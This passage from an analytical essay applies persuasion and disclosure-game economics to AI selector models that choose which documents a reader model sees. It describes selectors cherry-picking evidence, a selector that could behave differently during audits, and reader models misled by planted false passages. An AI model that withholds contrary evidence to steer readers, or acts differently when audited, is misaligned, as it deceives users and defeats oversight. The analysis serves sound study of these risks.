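The averaging rule also fails. If the vacuum cleaner's maker passes on as many favourable reviews as it can, up to three, a selection-naive reader's average belief that the battery is good, taken across many products, is about 88 per cent, although only half the batteries are good. Each update follows Bayes's rule but treats the reviews as drawn at random, when the maker selected them.

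Language models also break the averaging rule when nobody selects their evidence. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had a separate model rate how strongly language models held a view at the start and end of their reasoning. If beliefs follow the rule, the starting belief should not predict the direction of the change. On forecasting questions, debates about values and decisions on academic papers, it usually did, and models tended to move further towards the side they already favoured. Stronger violations also went with less accurate forecasts.

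*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) had earlier tested the same property over short sequences, to allow for the small errors any approximate learner would make. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that modern language models fail such tests even on simple synthetic data. So telling a reader the selector's policy would not be enough to make it behave like the receiver the theory assumes.

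Freezing the reader offers one protection if the developer chooses the reader well. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a receiver that can commit to its own responses can force full disclosure by announcing that it will take the sender's least favourite action whenever it is left uncertain. A store's developer could approximate this with a reader that answers "no" unless it has seen all twelve reviews. A selector rewarded for "yes" would then gain nothing by leaving any out. However, the reader must have the total number of reviews, and this approach gives up the short context that was often the reason for using a selector.

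A developer could also write the selector's policy into the reader's prompt. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that did this, but instead has the persuading model explain its own policy in its message. Nothing then makes the model follow the policy it describes. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that a sender can sometimes get the full-commitment payoff by disclosing verifiable results from private experiments, but the receiver there knows that the sender may be withholding some results and takes this into account.

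### Readers that learn the policy from past cases

A receiver that cannot see the policy might still infer it from a track record. Sood and Best (2025), in *Frequentist Persuasion*, study a receiver that knows nothing about the sender's motives. It sees *K* past cases, each a message paired with the true state, and estimates probabilities from their frequencies. If 6 of the 10 defendants reported as guilty turned out to be guilty, it assigns a probability of 0.6 to the next defendant reported as guilty being guilty. If a message does not appear in the past cases, the receiver takes its default action, which for the judge is to acquit.

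The prosecutor's usual best policy now works badly because it sets the true proportion of guilty defendants among those reported as guilty at exactly one half. In a large sample, the observed proportion falls below one half about half the time, and the judge then refuses to convict. The prosecutor's expected conviction rate drops from 60 to about 30 per cent, no better than under full disclosure. To stay credible, the prosecutor has to report fewer innocent defendants as guilty.

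Sood and Best prove that this makes some finite sample size best for the judge. Their formula gives these values for a prior of 0.3, with the two middle rows calculated approximately:

| Past cases the judge has seen | Innocent defendants reported as guilty | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 58% |
| 30 | about 25% | about 81% |
| 1,000 | about 36% | about 75% |
| No limit | 43% | 70% |

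With a single past case, the prosecutor does best to report everyone as guilty and hope that the defendant in that case was guilty. This leaves the judge worse off than having no information. With 30 cases, the judge is hard to fool but still unpredictable, so the prosecutor has to report more honestly. As the number of cases grows further, the judge becomes predictable, and the prosecutor can return to the policy that leaves the judge right 70 per cent of the time. This assumes that the prosecutor knows the sample size and adjusts to it. For any fixed policy, more data helps the judge.

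*Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) finds the same weakness over repeated rounds. It bounds the sender's loss when the receiver has to learn the signalling policy from experience. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds and grows as the receiver's beliefs approach the point where it would change its action. In an example where a city planner sends safety alerts, the policy designed for people who learn from experience got its value from two alerts, compared with four for the policy designed for people who already know the rule.

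Sood and Best also argue that a sender who shares the receiver's goals may withhold information. Their worked example does not support this. It has four equally likely states and four past cases. They calculate a value of about −0.09 for full disclosure and 0.11 for a policy that always sends the same message. But under full disclosure, the receiver has seen the relevant message before with probability 0.68, in which case it earns 1. Including the cases where the receiver falls back on its default, full disclosure has a value of about 0.76.

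The mechanism can still operate when the default is poor. Suppose a machine has ten equally likely faults, five electrical and five mechanical. The right repair earns 1, another repair of the same type 0.9, a repair of the wrong type −1, and doing nothing 0. A mechanic has seen four past cases and does nothing when a message did not appear in any of them. If the sender names the exact fault, the mechanic usually hasn't seen that message before, and the expected payoff is 0.34. If the sender says only "electrical" or "mechanical", it is 0.86. So even with a shared goal, full disclosure is best only if the receiver understands the messages.

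None of this helps a frozen reader directly, because its weights do not change with experience. Someone else would have to collect the record and put it into the prompt. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (Zhang and Li, 2026) works out what such a record must look like. In its model, a platform follows a fixed policy with some probability and otherwise sends whatever recommendation suits it, and users cannot tell which it has done. A trusted certifier publishes a sample of recommendations, each with the true state.

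Users can learn from this sample how far to trust each recommendation, without finding out which part came from the fixed policy. The equivalent for a selector would be an auditor who publishes a sample of contexts together with the full pools they were selected from. Zhang and Li assume that the platform cannot influence the sample and that the same policy stays in use afterwards. A selector that behaved differently during audits would violate the first assumption, and retraining it would violate the second.

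### An early trial with language models

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe *Efficient Model-agnostic Alignment via Bayesian Persuasion* as the first attempt to apply this theory to language model alignment. A small model, the Advisor, sends signals to improve the answers of another, usually larger model, the Receiver. The Advisor was either GPT-2 (124 million parameters) or Phi-2 (2.7 billion). The Receivers had between 2.7 and 34 billion parameters and stayed frozen.

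For each mathematics or programming problem, another language model first wrote a set of hints, usually seven, about, for example, the known data, the method and possible errors. The "state" was one of these hints. In training, the Advisor saw a hint and produced a short signal, and the software used Bayes's rule to turn the signal into a probability for each hint. The Advisor's reward was the log-probability of the correct answer, a form of accuracy reward. In the tests, the Receiver got one hint drawn from these probabilities.

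The average scores over eleven Receivers, in per cent, were:

| Test | No hints | All hints | One hint, no Advisor | One hint, GPT-2 | One hint, Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35.3 | 40.8 | 43.5 | 47.6 | 53.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 7.1 | 11.6 | 9.1 | 11.2 | 12.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.6 | 29.2 | 28.6 | 32.5 | 35.6 |

The Advisor clearly helped models much larger than itself, but it is doubtful that it persuaded them in Kamenica and Gentzkow's sense. Bai and colleagues write that the Advisor commits to its policy and announces it to the Receiver. But the Receiver's prompt contains only the question, one hint and an instruction to use it, with no mention that the hint was chosen. The software calculates the posterior, not the Receiver. The experiment is better described as using an accuracy reward to train a selector for a reader that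 isn't told about the selection.

The hints complicate the result. For a problem about meat sales, one hint lists the four daily amounts to add and says to subtract the planned total, which leaves only the arithmetic. A selector that learned to prefer such hints would be passing on most of the answer.

A Bayesian reader could never do worse with all the hints than with one of them, yet on all three tests the Receivers did better with the one hint that Phi-2's signal favoured than with all of them. Phi-2, acting as a Receiver, fell from 56.0 per cent on GSM8K with no hints to 41.0 with all of them. Bai and colleagues suggest that too much text disperses a model's attention or exceeds its limit. These were small models by current standards, but the result shows how an accuracy reward can favour leaving information out even when the selector and reader have the same objective.

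## Cherry-picking from a pool of true documents

A selector that may only copy passages cannot invent a favourable review, but it can leave out complaints. Economists study this situation in disclosure games, where a sender sees evidence that the receiver can check, then decides what to show. The oldest result in this literature is that withholding evidence should not help the sender at all.

### Why silence can give everything away

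Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the argument separately in 1981. Suppose the maker of a vacuum cleaner has a laboratory certificate giving the battery's running time, which is equally likely to be 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 minutes. The maker can show or withhold the certificate but cannot alter it. Whatever the actual running time is, the maker wants the buyer to expect a long one.

If every maker kept quiet, the buyer would expect 30 minutes, so makers with 40 or 50 would do better to show their certificates. The silent makers would then have 10, 20 or 30 minutes, an average of 20, so the maker with 30 would show its certificate too. The remaining two average 15, so the maker with 20 does the same. In the end the buyer takes silence to mean 10 minutes and knows every battery's running time, although no maker cared about informing anyone. Economists call this unravelling. *Communicating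 with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) traces it to the sender's lack of commitment. If a maker had been bound to silence before seeing its certificate, the buyer would still have expected 30 minutes.

The argument also works for the pool of twelve reviews, if the reader knows there are twelve and all of them would fit in the context. When the maker's selector shows only the four favourable ones, a sceptical reader counts the eight missing reviews as complaints. Its belief that the battery lasts falls to 3 per cent, the same as if it had seen the whole pool.

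People are less sceptical than this. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) had 414 students play a disclosure game with an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow. The sender saw the urn's colour and some balls from it, each marked with a letter from A to D. A red urn held 45 per cent As and 10 per cent Ds, and a yellow urn held the reverse. The receiver saw the balls the sender chose to show and estimated the probability that the urn was red. The receiver was paid for accurate estimates and the sender for high ones.

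When senders could show every ball they had, they showed about two-thirds of them, while the theory predicts at least about three-quarters. Receivers who saw no balls overestimated the probability of red by 10 to 15 percentage points, so senders benefited from hiding bad evidence.

### When the reader does not know how much there is

Unravelling also requires the buyer to know that a certificate exists. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when the buyer doesn't know this, makers with poor results can hide among those who were never tested. Suppose only half of the makers had their batteries tested, and untested batteries last 30 minutes on average. In equilibrium, the buyer expects about 26 minutes from a silent maker. Makers with results of 30 minutes or more show their certificates, and those with 10 or 20 keep quiet. This hurts the untested makers, because the buyer now expects 26 minutes from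 them instead of 30.

*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) extends the problem to large datasets of unknown size. The sender can drop records but not change them, and its best strategy is to make the remaining records look like a complete dataset from a better state of the world. Suppose, as before, that 70 per cent of reviewers praise a good battery and 30 per cent praise a poor one. A maker with a poor battery and 700 reviews has about 210 favourable ones and 490 complaints. If it drops 400 complaints, 70 per cent of the remaining 300 reviews are favourable, the same share as for a good battery.

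The amount of data this takes depends on one ratio:

*r* = max over outcomes *d* of *f*_good(*d*) ÷ *f*_poor(*d*)

Here *f*_good(*d*) is the share of outcome *d* in data from the good state, and *f*_poor(*d*) is its share in data from the poor state. For the reviews, *r* is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, so the maker of a poor battery needs about 2.3 times as many reviews as the maker it imitates. Gao proves that once the prior beliefs are fixed, such ratios completely determine the result, however many kinds of record the data contain.

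In Gao's two-state example the ratio is 1.5, the states are equally likely, and senders most often hold about half of the maximum amount of data. A receiver who gets good-looking data amounting to more than two-thirds of the maximum can be certain that the state is good, because a sender in the bad state could not have produced so much. At half of the maximum, the receiver believes there is a 57 per cent chance that the state is good. Below a third, that falls to 31 per cent, down from 50 per cent at the start, even if the sender has shown everything. Honest senders with little data therefore lose, senders with a lot of data and bad news gain, and the receiver learns less than it would from full disclosure.

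Gao also proves that no other equilibrium is better for the receiver, and that the loss disappears as the receiver becomes certain how much data the sender holds. In this equilibrium, a shortened dataset always looks like a natural complete one, so nobody can detect the omissions from the shown data alone. To detect omissions from a selector's context, an auditor would need to know at least the size of the pool, which is easy to supply because the search software can count the results.

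Sometimes the sender can also create new evidence in private. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who publicly commits to one experiment, like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, but can then run more and hide the results. If the receiver knows how many extra experiments the sender can run, the ability to hide results doesn't damage the sender's credibility. The sender can use all the extra experiments on uninformative tests and show every result, which proves that it has hidden nothing.

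If the receiver doesn't know the number, the sender's credibility depends on whether it would gain from revealing more. Suppose the receiver takes action 0 when its belief in the good state is below 1/3, action 2 between 1/3 and 2/3, and action 3 above that, and the sender's payoff equals the action. When the prior is low, the sender's best public experiment leads to a belief of either 0 or exactly 1/3. But at 1/3, the sender could run one more test that reveals the state and show the result only if it is good. That would raise the action from 2 to 3 in the good state and leave it at 2 in the bad one. A receiver who suspects this will no longer assume that silence means the sender ran no further test.

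Dai and colleagues call such a belief non-credible. Their main theorem applies when states and actions have a natural order, as they do here. The sender can get its full commitment payoff, whatever the receiver believes about its hidden capacity, only if the best public experiment never leads to a non-credible belief. In the proof, a sender with one extra test can copy a less capable sender and then use that test, so it must earn strictly more. If many capacities are likely enough, these gains add up to more than any sender can earn.

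The prosecutor passes this test. A conviction is already the best outcome for the prosecutor, and the judge acquits only defendants who are certainly innocent, so the prosecutor could gain nothing from a further test. The earlier outcome, in which the judge gains nothing from the report, is therefore still possible.

The paper also shows that suspicion can protect the reader. If the receiver thinks that any number of hidden tests is possible, there is an equilibrium in which it treats anything short of proof as the worst case and the sender reveals everything at the start. But this protection isn't guaranteed, because when one capacity is much more likely than the rest, there can also be an equilibrium close to the sender's favourite.

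Making communication easier does not necessarily help either. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) finds that agents who each pass evidence on to the next become more selective when communication gets easier. Showing one more good item proves that the item exists, but it also leads the next agent to infer that more bad items are hidden. In Dye's model, by contrast, there is only one item, so showing it proves that nothing is hidden, and a sender who is more likely to have evidence becomes less selective.

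### When only a few documents fit

When the whole pool does not fit into the context, some documents have to be left out, so their omission proves nothing. Milgrom's 1981 paper also covered this case, finding that a sender who can show only a fixed number of items, and always gains from a higher estimate, shows the most favourable ones.

Farina and colleagues build their experiment on this model. The sender sees *N* balls and can show up to *K* of them, and everyone knows both numbers. Suppose the receiver sees three As. The probability that the urn is red is 99 per cent if the sender had only three balls, 93 per cent if the sender picked the best three of ten, and 53 per cent if the sender picked the best three of fifty. The last figure is so low because fifty balls from a yellow urn also include three or more As in 89 per cent of cases. A selection-naive receiver would answer 99 per cent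 in all three cases.

The paper measures what the receiver learns by the correlation between the urn's true colour and the receiver's estimate, which rises and falls with the receiver's expected payoff. The theory predicts that a larger *K* always increases this correlation. If *K* stays the same, a larger *N* eventually reduces the correlation to zero, though not always steadily. When the sender shows three balls, a receiver who knows the rule learns more if they come from a pool of ten than from a pool of three. A sender with a red urn can nearly always find three As among ten balls, so a C among the best three is strong evidence of yellow.

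| Balls shown, out of balls held | Predicted correlation | Ideal reader facing the actual senders | Actual receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 of 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 of 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

With fifty balls, the senders were far more informative than the theory predicts. In the version where they could show three balls, a minority of 17 per cent picked the best balls when the urn was red but held back misleading A balls when it was yellow, and earned less as a result. A selector trained on a target reward has no obvious reason to hold back like this unless its earlier training gave it one, so the predicted figures are probably a better guide to how it would behave.

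The receivers understood the problem but didn't correct for it enough. Shown a single A, they estimated the probability of red at 82 per cent on average when the sender had one ball, and at 64 per cent when it had fifty. Across the four versions with selection, their estimates were 5 to 12 points too high. A mix of receivers who allowed for selection and receivers who ignored it explains the pattern. These receivers also knew *N*, which the reader of a selected context usually does not.

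Farina and colleagues conclude that rules against withholding would achieve little here, because senders with plenty of balls already filled nearly every slot. In their model, showing more items always helps the reader, as long as the reader can take them in. Shrinking the pool is riskier, because a careful reader can learn more from the best three items in a pool of ten than from all the items in a pool of three.

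### A single anecdote and a small difference of interest

The senders so far want a higher estimate whatever the truth. Haghtalab and colleagues study one that also cares about accuracy. The state θ is a number, and the receiver chooses an action *a*. Their payoffs are

*u*_R = −(*a* − θ − *M*_R)² and *u*_S = −(*a* − θ − *M*_S)²

The receiver's ideal action is θ + *M*_R and the sender's is θ + *M*_S. Both know the gap, Δ = *M*_S − *M*_R. If *M*_R is zero, the sender's payoff expands to −(*a* − θ)² + 2Δ(*a* − θ) − Δ², an accuracy reward plus a bonus of 2Δ for each unit the action rises. A small gap therefore describes a selector whose reward is mostly for accuracy but slightly favours one answer.

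The sender has *n* anecdotes, each equal to θ plus independent random noise, and must pass on exactly one, unaltered. It may also know more about θ than it can show. The receiver knows *n* and how the noise is distributed, but has no other information about θ.

If the receiver knows that the sender's anecdotes are too high by δ on average, it subtracts δ. The sender's best response to any fixed correction is to aim at a point some distance *r* above its own estimate of θ, and send the anecdote nearest to that point. In equilibrium the two must fit together:

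*r* − δ = Δ

In equilibrium, the sender aims at *r* but lands at δ on average, and the shortfall equals Δ, the gap between the players' preferences. Anecdotes are plentiful near the truth, so a sender aiming there would hit its target almost exactly. It would then gain by aiming a little higher than the receiver expects, the receiver would respond by subtracting more, and the cycle would repeat. The cycle stops only where anecdotes are so sparse that the sender falls short by Δ on average.

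A small gap therefore has a large effect. With ten anecdotes, standard normal noise (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and a sender who knows θ, a gap of just 0.2 makes the sender aim for an anecdote about 1.5 above the truth. The anecdote it sends is 1.3 above the truth on average, compared with 1.54 if it always sent the highest one. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the sender's choice converges to the highest anecdote as the gap grows, and that a smaller gap is enough to push the choice into the tail when there are more anecdotes.

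None of this persuades the receiver, because it subtracts the 1.3 and is right on average. But its estimate is less precise, since its loss is the variance of the chosen anecdote around the anecdote's expected value. With the gap of 0.2, the receiver's typical error (the root of its average squared error) is about 0.38, compared with 0.16 with no gap. The sender also does worse, because its expected loss is the same variance plus Δ².

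The sender and receiver would both do better if the sender could commit to its policy in advance. The sender could then no longer gain by exceeding the bias that the receiver expects, so its best policy would be the one that minimizes the variance, whatever the gap. For normal noise and many similar distributions, with enough anecdotes, that policy is to send the most representative anecdote, the one nearest to the sender's estimate of θ.

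There are exceptions with small pools. When a sender has three anecdotes with uniform noise and knows nothing else, always sending the middle one gives an average squared error of 0.05. A rule that sometimes sends the highest reduces the error to about 0.036, because with uniform noise the highest and lowest anecdotes provide more information about the sender's estimate than the middle one does.

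### Ten documents and a hundred

The table compares a few fixed rules under standard normal noise to show the size of these effects. Each document might be an independent measurement of the same quantity. The last column gives the standard deviation of the error that remains after a reader who knows the rule subtracts the average error.

| What the reader gets | Average error at face value | Spread left after correction |
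|---|---|---|
| One document at random | 0 | 1.00 |
| Highest of 10 | +1.54 | 0.59 |
| Highest of 100 | +2.51 | 0.43 |
| Of 10, the one nearest the truth | 0 | 0.16 |
| Of 10, the one nearest their average | 0 | 0.35 |
| The average of all 10 | 0 | 0.32 |

The document nearest the truth is off by about 0.115 on average, which corresponds to the spread of 0.16. Only a sender who already knows the truth can identify it. A selector that sees only the documents can pick the one nearest their average, and that document is nearly as good as all ten.

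When a reader sees one true document, the highest from a pool, a larger pool makes a careful reader more accurate and a selection-naive reader less accurate. The careful reader's typical error falls from 1 with a random document to 0.59 with the highest of ten, and it falls further with the highest of a hundred. The selection-naive reader's typical error rises from 1 with a random document to 1.65 with the highest of ten and 2.54 with the highest of a hundred.

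The reader also needs to know the pool's size to make the correction. A reader who assumes ten documents when there were a hundred subtracts 1.54 instead of 2.51, so their estimate is still about 0.97 too high.

Whether a large pool helps even a careful reader depends on how common extreme documents are. Haghtalab and colleagues compare an expert who has many anecdotes but different preferences with an ally who has few. With normal noise, the spread of the highest anecdote shrinks towards zero as the pool grows, so an expert with enough anecdotes is always the better source. But an expert who sends the highest of ten only just beats an ally who knows the truth and has two anecdotes (an error of 0.59 against 0.60). To beat an ally with ten, the expert would need more than a trillion.

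With Laplace noise, which has fatter tails, no number of anecdotes is enough. The highest anecdote keeps moving outwards as the pool grows, and its spread approaches 1.28 instead of shrinking. An ally with two anecdotes leaves a spread of 0.71, so the receiver prefers the ally whenever the expert's preferences are different enough. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest that this may explain why people ignore experts whose outlook differs from theirs, even if they could correct for the slant perfectly.

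### Readers that take documents at face value

Most of these results assume that the reader corrects for selection. The students only partly corrected for it, and true posts alone can also mislead language models.

When the gap is small, a frozen reader can be more accurate because it cannot respond to the selector. Suppose the gap is again 0.2 and the frozen reader is selection-naive, so it never subtracts anything to correct for selection. The selector's best response is then to aim just 0.2 above the truth, and the reader's typical error is about 0.25. The careful reader's error in equilibrium is larger, at 0.38, because its attempts to correct lead the selector to aim further above the truth.

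This depends on the selector being rewarded for accuracy. A pure target reward has no accuracy term, so the selector sends the highest of the ten documents, and the naive reader's typical error is 1.65, which is larger than it would be with a document drawn at random.

Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, ask whether the way evidence is arranged can protect such a reader. Their reader averages the observations it is shown with a fixed, lightly weighted benchmark, and infers nothing from what is missing. Two advocates control separate pools of observations, and one gains from a higher answer while the other gains from a lower one. Before anyone knows the facts, a platform decides how much exposure each side will get.

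Adding an observation raises an average only if the observation is above it. The upward advocate therefore shows everything above the final answer, and the downward advocate shows everything below it. Cao and Sun's first theorem is that, for any finite pools, every equilibrium leads to the same answer, which both advocates use as their cutoff.

In their example, a fifth of the observations in each pool are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the correct answer is 5. Each observation has its own slot, and a slot stays blank if its owner withholds the observation. With equal exposure, the upward and downward pulls on an answer *c* balance when

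½ × ⅕ × (9 − *c*) = ½ × ⅘ × (*c* − 4)

which gives *c* = 5. The upward advocate fills a fifth of its slots and the downward advocate four-fifths. The reader sees nines and fours in their true proportions without knowing that anyone selected them. But if each side can move the exposure of its blank slots to the observations it does show, nines and fours get equal weight and the answer becomes 6.5.

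In general, if both sides draw on the same kind of evidence, equal exposure with blank slots leads a naive reader to the correct answer as the pools grow, whatever the truth is. The answer is still less precise than under full disclosure. With uniformly distributed evidence and pools of equal size, its variance is 25 per cent higher. If the two sides draw on different kinds of evidence, the right division of exposure can depend on the truth, which is unknown, in which case no division fixed in advance is always correct.

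Letting each side reassign all its blank slots is much worse, because each advocate then shows only its most extreme observations. In large pools, the answer stops depending on the truth, so the reader does no better than by guessing the average of its prior.

A selector that fills a fixed number of places in a context resembles this last case, because each complaint it drops makes room for another favourable review. Language models do not average documents by assigned weights, so Cao and Sun's exact balance would not carry over. A developer could still give each document in the pool a numbered place and leave that place visibly empty when the selector drops its document. This would also show the reader how many documents there were, which a sceptical reader needs to know for unravelling.

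## When a skewed context makes the reader more accurate

Many readers weigh evidence incorrectly, and they can give more right answers when the context leaves out some true documents than when it includes the whole pool. If a reader weighs evidence correctly, a selector rewarded for the reader's accuracy gains nothing by withholding documents.

### Five articles and a reader that counts them

Suppose a user asks who runs a museum, and the pool holds five articles. Three are several years old and name Young, who was the director then. Two are recent and name Xu, the current director. All five were accurate when published, and comparing their dates shows that the answer is Xu. This reader ignores dates and gives the name that appears in the most articles.

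| Context | Reader's answer | Accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|
| All five articles | Young | 0 |
| Three old articles | Young | 0 |
| Two recent articles, one old | Xu | 1 |
| Two recent articles | Xu | 1 |
| One recent article | Xu | 1 |

There are 31 ways to choose at least one of the five articles. Only six give Xu a majority, and nine end in a tie. The selector can count on the reward only if Xu has a majority, which requires leaving out at least two of the three old articles that name Young.

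The last three rows earn the same reward, so the selector could include one old article and let the reader see that the sources disagree. But developers often want short contexts. Liang and colleagues add a bonus for skipped text whenever the final answer is correct. A bonus like that would favour the single recent article.

The five articles, read correctly, support Xu, and the one-sided context moves the reader towards Xu. Judged against the whole pool, the selector has in effect corrected the reader's mistake rather than misled it. A reader that compared the dates would answer "Xu" from all five articles, so the selector would gain nothing by hiding some. However, the selector must decide which articles are out of date before it hides them, and it will sometimes be wrong.

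### What the average accuracy hides

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions with two possible answers each, the reader gets 70 right when it sees the full pool, and the selector would get 80 right if it answered alone. Their errors are independent, so the selector is equally accurate on the questions the reader gets right and the ones the reader gets wrong.

| | Reader right from the full pool | Reader wrong from the full pool |
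|---|---|---|
| Selector right | 56 | 24 |
| Selector wrong | 14 | 6 |

If the selector passes on only the documents that support its own answer, and the reader follows them, the reader gets 80 questions right instead of 70. 24 answers change from wrong to right, and 14 change from right to wrong. The average reward shows only the net gain of 10 points. It would show the same gain if the selector had corrected 10 answers and made none wrong, or corrected 30 and made 20 wrong.

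Training gives the selector a score of 0 on each of the 14 spoiled answers, but the selector cannot recognize those questions when it chooses the context, because it is mistaken about them. It can do better only if it can identify, at least roughly, which questions it is more likely to get wrong. Suppose it is right 95 per cent of the time on half the questions and 65 per cent on the other half, while the reader is right 70 per cent of the time on both. The best policy is then to send one-sided contexts for the first half and the full pool for the second, which raises the reader's accuracy to 82.5 per cent.

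The one-sided policy also removes a useful warning, because a reader that sees only one side always agrees with the selector. If the reader saw the full pool and the selector gave its own answer separately, the two would agree on 62 questions and be right on 56 of them, or 90 per cent. They would disagree on the other 38, where the selector would be right only 63 per cent of the time. A user could treat disagreement as a reason to look more closely. Under the one-sided policy, if the selector's accuracy dropped to 50 per cent on an unfamiliar subject, the reader's would too, although the reader might still have reached 70 per cent with the full pool.

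Averages have hidden changes of this size in a real experiment. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gave medical exam questions to 11 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one condition, each question came with a true statement supporting the correct option and a false statement for every other option. With these statements added, 18.7 per cent of the answers that had been correct became wrong, but average accuracy only fell from 71.1 to 70.5 per cent. On a set of expert-level questions, about a quarter of the correct answers became wrong even as accuracy rose from 48.7 to 56.3 per cent, or roughly 20 questions gained and 12 lost in every 100.

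### When the reader's mistake follows a rule

Economists have extended the theory of persuasion to receivers that make mistakes. In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2022), Geoffroy de Clippel and Xu Zhang show that Kamenica and Gentzkow's method of stretching a string over a graph still works when the receiver's actual belief depends only on the prior and on the belief that Bayes's rule would have produced. The sender can then account for the distorted belief when planning.

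A small change to the prosecutor example shows why a sender that wants accuracy might withhold information from such a receiver. The prosecutor now wants correct verdicts, and the prior probability of guilt is still 30 per cent. The judge moves only halfway from the prior to the correct belief.

| Evidence | Defendants | Correct belief in guilt | Judge's belief | Verdict | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
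| Clears the defendant | 60 | 0% | 15% | Acquit | 60 |
| Weak case | 20 | 60% | 45% | Acquit | 8 |
| Strong case | 20 | 90% | 60% | Convict | 18 |

With full disclosure, the judge reaches 86 correct verdicts. If the prosecutor instead describes the weak and strong cases in the same words, the correct probability of guilt for each of the 40 defendants is 75 per cent. The judge puts it at 52.5 per cent and convicts them all. Thirty of those convictions are correct, which brings the total number of correct verdicts to 90. A Bayesian judge with full information would do no better. So a sender that shares the judge's goal gains by making weak cases look like strong ones.

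The reader in the museum example makes a different kind of mistake. The correct answer is Xu whether the context holds the two recent articles or all five, and a careful reader would be about equally confident in both cases. This reader gives different answers, so its belief depends on how the evidence looks as well as what it supports. De Clippel and Zhang's condition therefore fails, and correct beliefs alone are not enough to find the best context. A selector has to try contexts on the reader, as it does in training.

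### How language models weigh what they read

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure the effect of a context with a persuasion score. For a question *q* and a context *c*, the score compares the probability of each answer *a* with and without the context:

persuasion score = Σₐ *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) × ln[*p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) ÷ *p*(*a* | *q*)]

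A context that doesn't change the reader's belief scores 0. In the vacuum cleaner example, two complaints and one favourable review move the belief from 50 to 30 per cent and score 0.08. Three complaints score 0.43, and so do three favourable reviews. The score measures how far the belief moves but not the direction, so it cannot distinguish a context that informs from one that misleads.

Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, measure how far a context moves a model towards a chosen target answer. In its simplest form, their score is the rise in the target's probability, which was also the prosecutor's reward in the Old Bailey experiment. They found that contradictory information had more effect at the start or end of a context than in the middle. This difference was visible in the model's probabilities but not in its top answer.

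The size of the shift is a poor guide to how far the reader should trust the context. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) tested AdaCAD, which amplifies the context more when the context changes the model's prediction more. On wrong contexts, the average amplification was almost the same whether the model knew the right answer (0.375) or didn't (0.367). A large shift was therefore a sign of conflict between the context and the model's memory, but not of which was right. When the model knew the answer and the context was wrong, AdaCAD produced a wrong answer 70 per cent of the time. The unmodified model did so 20 per cent of the time, mostly because it declined to answer more often.

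Several features make a text persuasive without making it better evidence. Du and colleagues found that models with up to 12 billion parameters responded more to contexts that mentioned the person or place in the question. In 2024, Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein found that language models' choice of evidence depended on its relevance to the question and very little on its credibility.

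Repetition can also sway models, which is close to the fault in the museum example. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting tables about made-up people, places and products. The models generally preferred a table from a government source to one from a social media user. When the social media table appeared twice, under two different usernames, every model switched to it. The models also favoured the repeated table when both copies came from the same user, which adds no evidence. But when a single table listed two users as its sources, the models still preferred the government table. They were responding to repeated text more than to the number of people behind it, so three reprints of one old article could outweigh two independent recent ones. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped only partly. The models had to choose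 without reasoning step by step, and such reasoning might reduce the effect.

Readers are less likely to change their answers when they have seen a document from the other side. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that models that started with one document on each side of a question changed their answers much less often than models that started with only their own knowledge. In the medical experiment, Zhou and colleagues also gave the models one false statement by itself, which turned 51.5 per cent of correct answers wrong, compared with 18.7 per cent when the models saw the true statement as well. The second condition also included false statements for the other options, so the true statement may not explain the whole difference. Still, these results suggest that the 14 spoiled answers in the earlier example are a realistic worry, because a selector that drops contrary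 documents removes the text most likely to correct its own mistakes.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) shows that small models rarely resist a false passage when nothing in the context contradicts it. Setiawan took passages that answered a question and replaced the right name, date or number with a wrong one, for example changing the singer Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. The reader saw the altered passage with four others that did not contain the answer, and it could decline to respond. Across five sets of instructions and three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, 59.6 per cent of the answers repeated the planted error, 36.2 per cent were wrong in some other way, and 4.3 per cent were right.

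These figures exaggerate the models' gullibility somewhat. Without any documents, the models could answer only 12 per cent of the questions, so they usually lacked the knowledge to reject a false passage. More worryingly, they often answered even when told to abstain if the context was insufficient. Under those instructions, they almost never answered when the right passage was missing, but they answered 41.6 per cent of the time when the passage was false. The instructions made them check whether the context contained an answer, and the false passage contained one.

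### Whether stronger readers do better

Larger and newer models resist false context more often when they know the subject. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models false passages about news events from before and after the models' training data ended. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer for 42.7 per cent of the earlier events and 92.0 per cent of the later ones. For o4-mini, the figures were 33.9 and 80.5 per cent. Following the context is not clearly a mistake for the later events, since the model has no other information about them. But developers most need retrieval for those questions, so the selector has the most influence over the answers.

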